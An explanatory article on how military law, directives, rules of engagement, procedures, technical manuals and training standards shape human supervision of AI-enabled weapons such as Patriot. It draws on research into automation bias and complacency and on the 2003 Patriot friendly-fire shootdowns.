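# Writing military rules, manuals and training for AI-enabled weapons around the limits of human-machine interaction

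## AI-enabled weapons, the chain of command and its written rules

An AI-enabled weapon uses software to do part of the work of finding, identifying, selecting or engaging a target. Armed forces have used such weapons for decades, at first mostly to shoot down missiles and aircraft. They control these weapons much as they control any other, through a chain of command and the orders, manuals and training standards that govern it. Most of these documents give a person a job alongside the machine, such as approving a target, watching a screen or stopping an engagement that has gone wrong. Psychologists and accident investigators have found that people often do these jobs badly and fail in recurring ways. Rule writers therefore have to plan for supervisors who will sometimes miss the machine's errors.

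### What the software does

"AI" is a loose term. Some AI-enabled weapons follow fixed rules that programmers wrote, while others use machine learning, in which software picks up patterns from examples. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Saying "AI"* that a concern about one kind of military system often does not apply to another, so it helps to consider an air defence weapon, a munition and a target-listing program separately.

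The Patriot, an American surface-to-air missile system that entered service in 1985, can fire by itself. A battery has one radar, a control station for the crew and a set of launchers. When the radar picks up an object, the software builds a track (a running record of position, speed and heading), works out what the object probably is, ranks it against other threats and computes when an interceptor could reach it. In a 1987 manual, the U.S. Army described Patriot as its first fully automated, software-driven air defence weapon, with automatic and semiautomatic settings for engagement and automatic and manual settings for identification. Each setting, or mode, determines which steps the machine performs and which a person performs, and the crew can change modes with a switch. In semiautomatic engagement, the software recommends a shot and an operator fires. In automatic engagement, the software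 fires unless an operator stops it.

A munition that searches for its own target is different because the people who launch it may never see what it hits. The Israeli Harpy drone is an old example. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* describes how it circles over an area for up to nine hours, listens for radio emissions that match a stored library of enemy radars, then homes in on the source and attacks. It needs no machine learning. The launching unit chooses the area, the time and the contents of the library, and has no role after launch.

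Newer munitions recognise targets from images. Hanwha Aerospace of South Korea advertises an anti-tank missile, the Cheongeom, whose algorithm learned from more than 800,000 frames and can lock on to a fixed target in an emergency without the operator. Wood and colleagues note that this is a little over nine hours of footage at cinema speed, and they doubt that it is enough. The comparison is rough, because well-chosen stills carry more variety than film does, but a commander can learn very little from the frame count about when the missile will be wrong. Ukrainian firms sell modules that finish a drone's attack after jamming has cut the radio link, so the enemy determines when the human role ends.

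A decision-support system recommends targets or actions to people, who then decide what to do; it does not fire weapons itself. The best-known example is Lavender, which the Israel Defense Forces have used in targeting. Public knowledge of it comes mainly from journalists' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts. According to Wood and colleagues, Lavender combines phone and messaging records, social-media connections and changes of address into a risk score for each person, then flags the people with the highest scores for possible attack. A companion system, Gospel, proposes buildings, tunnels and other structures as targets. Israel maintains that a human operator must approve every lethal or destructive action.

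*Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software of this sort should count as a weapon once it can select targets and direct fire without an operator, which the paper expects soon. Existing Department of Defense policy, set out in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), treats a weapon system whose software finds, cues and ranks targets as semi-autonomous if an operator keeps control over which of them to engage. That classification therefore depends on whether the person who approves the list of targets is really deciding which to engage.

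### In, on and out of the loop

People who write about these weapons use three phrases for the human role. A human is in the loop when they must approve an engagement before it happens, on the loop when the weapon engages on its own but they can stop it, and out of the loop when nobody can step in after activation.

If the operator does nothing, a weapon with a human in the loop does not fire, but one with a human on the loop does. Distraction therefore leads to a missed shot in the first arrangement and possibly an unwanted one in the second. If the operator approves whatever appears on the screen, the two arrangements are nearly the same.

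The phrases "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop" fit a single step of an engagement better than they fit a whole weapon. A person decides to launch a Harpy but is out of the loop when it picks a radar to attack. A Patriot crew goes from in the loop to on the loop when someone changes the system's mode. The Department of Defense avoids these phrases. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. An operator-supervised system is an autonomous weapon system whose operator can step in and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". To meet that condition, the operator needs enough time to step in as well as a way to stop the engagement.

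Even a senior officer can misread the policy as stricter than it is. In 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, a division chief in the Pentagon's counter-drone office, said that existing policy required a human within the decision cycle to authorise an engagement. CSIS replied that no Pentagon policy contained such a requirement, and the 2023 edition of the directive does not contain one either. Pelini's job was to set requirements for the kind of defensive weapon on which the policy is most lenient. Such misreadings matter because people act on what they believe a rule says.

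International forums also have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons, the Congressional Research Service (2026) notes. A weapon's hardware may not settle how to classify it either. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* observes that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously, and that only doctrine and policy keep them semi-autonomous in service. The human role in these weapons therefore depends on written rules, and nothing in the machine enforces it if the rules are vague or the crew departs from them.

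### Who stands where

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (June 2026) defined the chain of command as a "properly designated succession of individuals" who exercise authority, direction and control towards a lawful objective. The political authority at the top, which in the United States is the president and the defense secretary, decides whether to use force and sets the outer limits on it.

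For an AI-enabled weapon, the important commander is the one who authorises its mode, because the mode determines whether the crew approves shots or only watches them. This commander may be far from the console and may give the order hours before anything appears on the radar. A staff prepares the plans, intelligence and target lists. A legal adviser tells the commander whether a plan or target complies with the law, but the commander decides. Air defence also has a fire direction centre between the staff and the crew. The U.S. Army's *FM 44-100-2* explains that this centre receives target intelligence and fire control orders and turns them into directions for firing. The crew leader is responsible for what happens at the console during a shift, and the operator works the screen and switches.

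Decision-support systems move the human work up this chain. Analysts, lawyers and a commander look at the recommended target, and the crew that fires may receive only coordinates. The staff have to do any checking of the software's output, because the crew has nothing to check it against.

The chain of command can change. The Pentagon wants a new four-star headquarters for unmanned forces to reach initial operational capability by October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). A new unified command needs authorisation from Congress, but the officials in charge wrote that without legislation the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". They describe the command's mission largely as building and sustaining unmanned forces, so it is unclear where the command would stand between a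 regional commander and a firing crew.

### The documents, from law to training standard

Seven kinds of document govern what these people do. The pace of change in the table is a rough guide, and countries differ.

| Document | Who writes it | Whom it binds | Usual pace of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Legislatures; states, by treaty | The state and everyone in its forces | Years |
| Policy directive | The defence ministry | The ministry, the services, senior commanders | Years, sometimes months |
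| Doctrine | Service schools and joint staffs | Guides commanders and trainers, with room for judgement | Several years |
| Rules of engagement | Senior commanders, with political approval | All units in an operation | Hours to weeks |
| Operating procedures | The service, then the unit | A crew or staff section | Days to months |
| Technical manual | The programme office and the manufacturer | Operators and maintainers | With new hardware or software, if the writers keep up |
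| Training standard | Service schools and training commands | Instructors, units, crews | Months to years |

A lower-level document may make the rules in a higher one stricter but may not relax them. The details of the human role that each document can usefully set depend on how close its writers are to the console and how quickly they can correct a mistake.

The law sets rules that no commander may waive, above all that forces may attack only lawful targets. It rarely covers details such as what an operator's screen must show, although legislators sometimes try to write more specific rules. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a 2026 proposal that would require by statute that operators be able to supervise the weapons, that an engagement can be ended, and that the data and logic behind target selection be recorded.

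A policy directive can set what a weapon's design must allow and who must approve the weapon before it enters service. The American directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase that Arms Control Today notes has lacked a clear definition. The White House ordered an update within 90 days of 5 June 2026 and yearly reviews thereafter. That deadline passed in early September, but the January 2023 edition still appears to be the latest public version. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that in late September the defense secretary told the services to finish legal reviews of counter-drone weapons within ten days of receiving the necessary information, but left the rules on their operational use unchanged. Procurement moves faster than rule-making, so new equipment can reach a crew well before anyone has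 rethought the rules for using it.

Doctrine describes how a force fights and which level of command controls what. The U.S. Army (2020) replaced its 2015 manual on air and missile defence, and its air defence school bases courses on the new edition. The new edition is organised by level of command, whereas earlier ones were organised by system. Doctrine of this kind can settle which headquarters controls a battery's fire, but it is poorly suited to telling an operator what to look at.

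Rules of engagement are orders that state when, against what and on whose authority force may be used. They can reserve the decision to use an automatic mode for a higher commander, or require a second source of identification before a crew fires at an aircraft. In air defence, a short additional order, the weapons control status (hold, tight or free), sets how certain the crew must be before firing. The great advantage of such orders is that commanders can change them quickly. A commander who learns at noon that friendly aircraft are returning without working transponders can restrict fire by the afternoon. But the orders are brief and general, and telling a crew to be certain does not make it better at distinguishing a friendly aircraft from a missile.

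An operating procedure is the written sequence of steps that a crew or staff follows when using a system. It specifies who reads which display and in what order, who speaks to whom, and who presses the button. Units add their own versions to the service's. The handbook of the Islander Battalion Army ROTC (2022), a university cadet unit, has pages on weapons control status and on clearing weapons. Cadets do not run missile batteries, but the handbook shows that written procedures extend even to cadet units.

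The technical manual covers what the machine does and, if written candidly, the conditions it has been tested in and approved for. An operator has few other places to learn which objects the software confuses. Keeping such a manual consistent with the other documents crews use is hard. One reading list for Patriot gunners, RallyPoint's *Patriot Master Gunner*, includes a gunnery programme of December 2008, a battalion manual of July 2010, a volume on tactics of November 2010, and technical manuals marked only "current". The list is an informal source, but a crew that studied from it would have learned one weapon from documents written in different years.

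A training standard sets out what people must be able to do before they work at the console. Under the directive, the services must certify that operators have trained in a system's capabilities, doctrine and procedures so that they can exercise that same human judgement. The other documents all assume that operators have the ability they need, and the training standard is the one a force can use to find out whether they do.

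### One engagement

Suppose a Patriot battery guards an airfield, and its higher commander, who expects a missile raid, has authorised automatic engagement. An object appears 70 kilometres away, closing at one kilometre per second. To hit it in time, an interceptor must launch before the object is 30 kilometres away, which leaves 40 seconds. The software takes five seconds to label the object a hostile missile. (These figures are invented.)

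Many of the written rules have already taken effect. The law forbids the crew to shoot down an airliner. Under the policy directive, the weapon is in service as an operator-supervised system, which assumes that someone can stop it. Doctrine gives a battalion headquarters control of the battery's fire, and the rules of engagement allow the battery to fire at missiles heading for the airfield. The weapons control status is "tight", so the crew may engage only what it has identified as hostile.

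The operating procedure now requires the operator to compare the label with the object's height, speed and transponder reply, which takes ten seconds. The object is levelling off, which a missile on that path should not do. When the evidence conflicts, the crew leader must call battalion, which takes fifteen seconds. Ten seconds remain, and the interceptor launches if nobody acts. The technical manual may have a paragraph on aircraft that the software mistakes for missiles, but nobody has time to look it up, so it helps only if the operator learned it in training. If the label was correct in every drill, the crew has practised agreeing with it.

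Each author in this story wrote something reasonable, but each left the operator to catch the last error. The operator had ten seconds and long experience of the machine being right. People in that position tend to go along with the machine's output instead of checking other evidence, which researchers call automation bias, and to watch the machine less closely because it has usually worked, which they call complacency. The Department of Defense lists human error and faulty human-machine interaction among the causes of weapon failure. What must the rules of engagement, procedures, manuals and training standards say if the person supervising the machine is fallible in known ways?

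## How people over-trust and lose track of automated systems

Most of what researchers know about how people supervise machines comes from process plants, cockpits and cars, and was learned long before AI-enabled weapons drew much attention. In the classic paper on the problem, *Ironies of Automation*, the British psychologist Bainbridge (1983) argued that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The operator usually has to watch the machine for faults and take over when one occurs. People do both jobs badly, and automation makes them worse by removing the practice that used to keep them competent.

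Plants install computers because computers can weigh more variables than people can, and do it faster. The operator then has to check decisions that no person could have made in the time available. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task", since the operator can judge only whether a decision looks acceptable. Taking over is no easier, because a machine usually needs help when something unusual has gone wrong. The operator then needs more skill than normal, after a long time without practice.

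Bainbridge also found it ironic that plants train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to use their own intelligence when the instructions don't cover a situation. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends the point to training and procedures in general, arguing that safety specialists tend to treat variation in how people work as a liability, although their procedures would fail if people did not adapt them. So a rule that tries to script every action at a weapon console may prevent the operator from using the judgement that justified having one there.

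Bainbridge wrote about industrial plants and drew on other people's studies. Later researchers tested parts of her argument and found several separate ways supervision fails.

### Complacency

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, explains complacency through attention rather than laziness. They found that it occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention. An operator who also has to answer a radio and keep a log looks less often at a display that has been right all week, and may miss an error that the machine makes between glances.

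On this account, an operator with limited attention reasonably relies on the automation, and doing so nearly always works out. That helps explain why Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in experts as well as novices, and why simple practice did not remove it. An order to "remain vigilant" does not reduce the other demands on the operator's attention, such as the radio.

People monitor an automated system less well when its reliability is constant than when it varies, and they monitor it better if they get manual control back from time to time. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* reproduces both findings in a computer simulation of a human operator.

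People may also take more risks with equipment they think is safe. *Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming* (Christianson, Cooke and Herdt, 2023), by two serving American officers and a defence researcher, cites drivers with anti-lock brakes who drove faster and closer to the car in front. It adds that later research found the link between safety equipment and risk-taking less simple than economists first claimed.

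### Automation bias

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. An operator makes an error of commission by following a wrong output, for example by firing at an airliner that the software has labeled a missile. An error of omission occurs when the operator overlooks something because the software failed to flag it, such as an incoming aircraft that is visible on the raw radar picture.

Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, compared automation bias and complacency at the first failure after a run of correct advice. They linked automation bias to wrong advice and complacency to missing advice. Parasuraman and Manzey argue that the two overlap because both come from how people direct their attention. A complacent operator does not look at the raw data, while a biased operator may look at it and still give it no weight. Bainbridge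 had noticed something similar in control rooms, where managers made operators keep a log to hold their attention, but the operators wrote down numbers without noticing what they were. A procedure that only requires an operator to look at a second display may therefore achieve little.

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) warn in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that automation bias can lead even knowledgeable users into obvious errors, and they trace it through Tesla crashes, airliner accidents and incidents in American air defence. The effect can also persist after people stop using the system. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people who had classified items with a biased AI kept making its errors without it, and carried the bias over to ambiguous items. Switching a weapon to manual may therefore not restore a crew's independent judgement straight away.

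### Advice on whether to kill

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments that come closer to a targeting decision. Participants played a drone operator who had to kill enemies and spare civilians, with a robot as adviser.

In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight grey aerial pictures of buildings for 0.65 seconds each, four marked with a symbol for enemies and four with a symbol for civilian allies. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. They answered, rated their confidence from 0 to 100, heard whether the robot agreed, then answered and rated their confidence again. Finally, they chose whether to fire a missile or withdraw.

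The robot's advice was worthless because it disagreed with participants in half the trials regardless of the truth. Participants did not know this, and nobody told them during the task whether they had been right. But the robot had told them at the start that it could be wrong and that the decision was theirs. The experimenters had also shown them pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike so that they would take the task seriously.

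| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 students, in a laboratory | 423 American adults, online |
| First identification correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Kept their identification when the robot agreed | 98.8% | 97.8% |
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Reversed their choice about firing when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Identification correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

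After a disagreement, the online group would have done better by tossing a coin. (The loss of accuracy applies only to the half of the trials in which the robot disagreed.)

The robot's appearance made little difference. In the first experiment, people deferred about equally to a life-sized robot in the room and to a projected one. In the second, people changed their identifications in 67.9% of disagreements with a humanoid and 65.1% of disagreements with a plain device that showed its answer in a text box. These results suggest that people may defer to a targeting screen even though it doesn't look human.

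Participants' initial doubt made more difference. In the first experiment, those who kept their answers when the robot disagreed had an average initial confidence of about 66, compared with about 49 for those who changed them. People who thought the robot intelligent changed their answers more often. Participants showed some caution by being less willing to change an identification of civilians than an identification of enemies.

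It would be a mistake to apply the 58% or the 67% to a missile battery. Holbrook and colleagues used pilot trials to adjust the difficulty so that people would feel unsure, which must have raised the number who changed their minds. They say that the task was not very stressful and does not resemble military target identification, and that the work should be repeated with trained personnel. Participants had no second sensor and no colleague to ask, so the robot's opinion was the only new evidence they received. Changing their answer was fairly sensible, because their memory was hazy and they believed the robot was better at the task. They overestimated the robot's ability, and its frequent disagreement with them was almost the only evidence that could have corrected that belief.

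The experiments also had no group with a human adviser, so they cannot show whether people defer to machines in particular or to any partner who seems competent. They do show that some popular safeguards can fail. Participants still deferred to the robot despite being warned that it was fallible, thinking about children being killed, and committing to their own answers before hearing the robot's.

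### Losing track

Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening around them and what is likely to happen next. People build it by doing the work. Bainbridge observed that plant operators keep in mind their earlier predictions and decisions about the process more than raw readings, and that this knowledge takes time to build. Some came into the control room fifteen minutes to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. A person who has only monitored has less of this knowledge, and so has very little to go on if they must act at once.

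How aware people stay of a situation while using automation depends largely on what they do with the attention it frees. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review of driving studies, found that drivers using automation lost situation awareness, compared with manual driving, when they turned to other tasks. A highly automated car lets drivers turn to other tasks, while a car that only keeps its distance from the one ahead still requires them to watch the road. For partial automation, which falls between the two, Vasta and Biondi (2025) note in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* that earlier studies disagreed about whether it changes a driver's workload or how often the driver looks away.

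Operators' attention also fades when almost nothing happens, even if they are not busy and do not trust the machine. Citing laboratory studies, Bainbridge put the limit on sustained attention in these conditions at about half an hour, even for a highly motivated person. She concluded that an alarm has to do the monitoring, which raises the question of who will notice when the alarm is broken. The laboratory tasks resemble a quiet night watch, but not work at a console in the middle of a raid.

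Mode confusion occurs when an operator believes a machine is in one setting but it is in another. It is most likely when a system has many settings, when someone else changes them, or when the display shows the current setting only faintly. A Patriot operator who wrongly believes engagement is semiautomatic will assume that doing nothing is safe, but the system will launch a missile automatically.

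Manual skill decays more slowly, over months and years. In studies that Bainbridge cites, experienced plant operators moved a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while novices overshot and corrected repeatedly. Timing skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may control the plant like a novice, and may be unable to tell whether a bad reading comes from a fault or from their own clumsy correction. She worried that the automated plants of her day depended on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would not have those skills. A force that trains new crews mainly in automatic modes would run the same risk.

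### More automation and worse recovery

If these failures come from handing work to machines, handing over more should make them worse. Psychologists call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree has further to fall. More automation improves performance while it works, but makes people cope worse when it stops.

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, the effect's main defenders, make their case in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, where DOA stands for degree of automation. They rely on a 2014 meta-analysis that pooled 18 experiments. It ranked the systems within each experiment by how much of the work the machine did, then used Kendall's tau to measure how closely that ranking matched the ranking of people's performance. Tau runs from −1 (exactly opposite orders) through 0 (no relation) to +1 (the same order). For routine work the average was +0.51, so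 more automation generally helped. But performance tended to fall with more automation when people had to resume a task by hand after the machine broke down (an average of −0.34). Situation awareness also tended to fall (−0.29), although only five of the eleven experiments that measured it found a loss.

The type of work handed over seemed to matter most. Six experiments compared machines that only gathered and analysed information with machines that also recommended or chose an action. Among these, the average for routine work rose to +0.68 and the average for recovery dropped to −0.90, though only two of the six measured recovery. If this difference is real, it is a problem for weapons policy, because Patriot's semiautomatic mode and decision-support systems keep a human in the loop but still recommend actions, which puts them in the group where recovery is poor.

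The participants in 14 of the 18 experiments were students. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) therefore tested the effect on expert operators doing realistic tasks in a full-scale plant simulator. Their paper, *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, reported no trade-off. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that the simulation and its measures could not support such a strong conclusion.

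A missile crew resembles those experts more than it resembles students, which favours the sceptics. But plant operators often have minutes to work out what has happened, while a crew may have seconds. Rule writers would be prudent to assume that crews recover less well when the machine has been choosing the shots, and to treat the size of the difference as unknown.

### Rejecting good advice

People can also trust automation too little. Algorithm aversion means rejecting a machine's output when it is more reliable than one's own judgement. Parasuraman and Riley, in *Humans and Automation*, called over-reliance on automation "misuse" and neglect of it "disuse". Bainbridge knew of a plant where the operators switched to manual on the night shift unless a manager was present. She attributed this partly to pride in skill, since a job reduced to monitoring loses status. False alarms and visible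 mistakes can also lead operators to neglect automation, which in air defence may let a missile through.

Taking over from an automated system can itself be a mistake. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives the example of the F/A-18 fighter, whose pilots must keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch from a carrier. The flight computer sets the aircraft's angle better than they can, and a manual correction makes a crash more likely. Under the Navy's manual, pilots must stay out of the loop but monitor the launch closely.

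People's trust in a machine seems to depend on what they are asking it. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advisers in military ethical decisions, participants who had a robot adviser often doubted that software could understand right and wrong. One called it "useful for intel, but I do not particularly trust it for advice". Such comments record people's opinions of the adviser, which may differ from its influence on them. They also suggest that an officer who would never let software decide whether to strike might still let it identify the people in a building as enemy fighters, which largely settles the decision to strike. In the drone experiments, participants who changed their identification usually changed their decision about firing to match.

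### What written rules can change

People have limited attention and cannot check a computer's calculations in real time. Orders and procedures cannot remove these limits, but they can change the conditions in which people reach them. The evidence suggests that the relevant conditions are workload, time pressure and the machine's reliability.

Workload is the easiest factor to change. People watching an automatic weapon are more likely to become complacent if they also have to run the radio, because other tasks compete for their attention. But if watching is their only duty, their vigilance fades when nothing happens. Shorter watches and regular spells of manual work address both problems.

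Extra time helps only if the operator can use it to check the machine's advice. Participants in the drone experiments had no time limit, and most still gave way to the robot. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think before they see the machine's advice, or showing it only on request. They cite an experiment in which such measures reduced over-trust, though the task was planning healthy meals. Their own participants had already answered once before hearing the robot, so a first opinion is probably not enough unless the operator also has independent evidence to test it against. When an engagement allows only seconds, that checking has to happen earlier, when a commander decides which mode to authorise and where.

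Reliability is harder to address, because people scrutinize a machine less when it fails less often. Written rules can restrict a weapon to conditions in which it has tested well and give operators its error rate in those conditions. They should not call for false errors during live operation to keep people alert, since Bainbridge warned that operators would then stop trusting the system. She preferred simulator practice for rare events and thought the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get little practice at work.

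## What air defence accidents show about rules and training

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. The crews were soldiers following orders in a war, so these incidents are more direct evidence of how people use weapon consoles than experiments on students. But the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, published only a summary of its inquiry and noted that investigators often had too little data to determine exact causes.

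### The Tornado

Patriot batteries were deployed in the war to stop ballistic missiles. According to the Board, they had no assigned role against aircraft, but they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's emissions.

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to Ali Al Salem Air Base in Kuwait. (The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* dates the loss to 22 March because it was not yet midnight in London.) Patriot's software labelled the jet an anti-radiation missile. Identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which answers a coded radio query, should have exposed the mistake, but no friendly reply reached the battery. British investigators suspected that the Tornado's IFF had lost power. FlightGlobal (2004) reported that the aircrew could not have known, because the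 equipment appeared to be working normally.

The Patriot crew had few other ways to check the label. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach battalion headquarters only by radio relay through another battery, according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*. FlightGlobal's description of the battery as "autonomous" seems to refer to this isolation rather than to automatic firing. The crew had about a minute to decide, according to the British inquiry quoted in *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024), a study of software in military accidents. They accepted the label and fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

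Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that the battery had misidentified the aircraft while following its self-defence rules of engagement. The Register's *'System error' downed RAF Tornado* (2004) quotes him as also blaming the "wide classification criteria" in Patriot's software. Under those criteria, the software could evidently classify a jet returning home as an anti-radiation missile, so the crew's permission to shoot at such missiles was in practice permission to shoot at anything the software labelled as one.

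### The F/A-18

Two days later a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and destroyed its radar with a missile, but nobody was hurt. Aircrew had come to see the batteries as a threat, and Montgomery (2019), in *Trust in the Machine*, quotes an anonymous pilot who was relieved that the Patriots had one fewer radar to target aircraft with.

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders apparently wanted a further check before any launch. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that the system could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, describes what followed in *Patriot Wars* (2017).

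About a week after the F-16 incident, radar interference produced a false track, which the software labelled a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted to prepare them, but the batteries were still in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker searched for a ballistic missile that did not exist and found a U.S. Navy F/A-18 instead, and the interceptor killed the pilot.

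With the launchers on standby, the batteries would not fire if nobody acted, even in automatic mode. But in that mode, a routine order to prepare the launchers had the effect of an order to shoot. To prepare without firing, the tactical director first had to take the batteries out of automatic mode. Hawley thinks the director either did not know they were in that mode or forgot under pressure.

Accounts of this shootdown conflict. A 2019 report by the Center for Naval Analyses, quoted by Brookings, says the operator approved Patriot's recommendation to fire "without independent scrutiny of the information available to him". Kahn and colleagues also state that a person confirmed the shot in some of the 2003 incidents, with Patriot in semiautomatic mode. If Hawley is right, a badly designed precaution caused the launch, whereas if the Center is right, human approval, the precaution most people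 would propose, was already in place and didn't prevent it. In both accounts, nobody checked the label against other evidence before launch.

An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not ending the engagement after launch. Hawley thought this was unfair and attributed it to hindsight, because the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do.

The Air Force, which controls Patriot units in operations, then withdrew their authority to fire, even in self-defence. Batteries had to request permission for each shot, and a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for that. Hawley judged that the order had taken Patriot out of the fight, but luckily no more missiles came.

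The Army later adopted a narrower restriction. Under the manual that Brookings cites, crews may engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles only in manual mode, but typically engage ballistic and anti-radiation missiles in automatic mode. This rule relies on the software to identify the target correctly, so it might not have saved the Tornado, which Patriot had labelled an anti-radiation missile.

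### Rare attacks and false alarms

The Defense Science Board considered Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. The batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, with eight clear successes and one probable success. The Board blamed the friendly-fire incidents partly on IFF, which had performed very poorly in the war and in many earlier exercises. The Board was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed it. It also found that Patriot batteries, radar aircraft and Aegis ships did not share information well enough to give crews a common picture of the sky.

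The Board also found that Patriot's operating protocol was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. This approach would make sense under heavy missile attack, but in Iraq there were few missiles and many friendly aircraft.

A simple calculation shows why this matters. Brookings, citing the Board, gives nine missile attacks and 41,000 aircraft sorties in the first 30 days. Count each attack and each sortie as one track. Suppose that the software detects all nine attacks but mislabels one friendly aircraft in 1,000 as a missile. (This error rate is illustrative.) It then raises 41 false alarms and nine real ones:

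41,000 × 1/1,000 = 41 false alarms

41 ÷ (41 + 9) = 82% of alarms false

The software is right about 99.9% of friendly aircraft, yet more than four in five of its alarms are wrong. An operator who has heard only the 99.9% will trust an alarm far too much. The result depends on the amount of traffic as well as the quality of the software:

| Friendly aircraft mislabelled | Missile attacks | False alarms | Share of alarms that are false |
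|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 9 | 41 | 82% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9 | about 4 | 31% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 900 | 41 | 4% |

If there were 900 attacks instead of nine, crews would be right to trust the same software as much as the Army taught them to. A crew that drills mainly on missile raids practises in the conditions of the bottom row, where attacks are common, but may then fight in those of the top row, where they are rare.

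Real conditions were more complicated. About 60 Patriot fire units were in the field, and the Board estimated that there were millions of possible observations of friendly aircraft, so the software had far more than one chance per sortie to make a mistake. Errors would also be more common for aircraft whose flight paths resemble a missile's. An 82% chance of a false alarm does not mean that a crew should always hold fire, because a missed missile can kill many people, and the coalition feared chemical warheads.

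The calculation does show how much an independent check can help, and IFF was supposed to be such a check. One that cleared 95% of the mislabelled aircraft and no missiles would reduce the 41 false alarms to about two.

### Why the crews trusted the label

Two losses in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,000, but two of the Patriot units' 11 engagements, or 18%, were against friendly aircraft. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre at Fort Bliss, found the 18% rate unacceptable. In 2004 he asked the Army Research Laboratory how to keep operators vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

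Hawley's explanation starts with decisions made decades before the war. Engineers had adapted the logic of Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, an American system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where the sky is more crowded and mistakes are more likely. When the Army first fielded Patriot, it issued guidance against using automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi Scud missiles flew too fast for people to control each step of an engagement, so crews switched to automatic mode. Its apparent success persuaded the Army to rely on it.

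*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that operational tests showed the software sometimes misclassified what it tracked. The developers did not fully fix the problem, and the Army did not cover it in operator training or procedures. Units encouraged crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system without question. Training consisted largely of rote drills, and the Army often put inexperienced people in key battery and battalion posts. The Army's own board of inquiry concluded that Patriot was "too lethal" for crews with such limited training.

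According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot control officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had atrophied.

For anyone who writes manuals, the most important detail is that testers knew before the war that Patriot could misclassify aircraft. That finding stayed in test reports and never reached the people who had a minute to decide whether to fire.

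Hawley had a stake in this diagnosis, because he had warned against relying on automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper and the accidents vindicated him. But the Defense Science Board and the Army's board of inquiry made much the same criticisms. In 2017 Hawley reported that operators were still making similar mistakes in operational tests when events departed from the script, even though the Army had added incidents like those of 2003 to its training. He wanted longer and harder training but doubted that any amount could make people reliable monitors.

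### Patriot and Aegis

If the Army's rules and habits caused the trouble, a service that used similar automation differently should have had different accidents. Kahn and colleagues compare the Army with the U.S. Navy, whose cruisers and destroyers use the Aegis air defence system. The table combines their account with Montgomery's.

| | Army Patriot | Navy Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic identification | Software labels tracks by location, speed, IFF and emissions | Software labels tracks by similar criteria, under rules that the crew switches on |
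| A person must fire | Semiautomatic mode | "Auto SM" setting |
| The system fires unless a person stops it | Automatic mode | "Auto-Special" setting |
| Usual practice | Automatic engagement, the default in Army guidance of 2002 | A person decides, normally the commanding officer |
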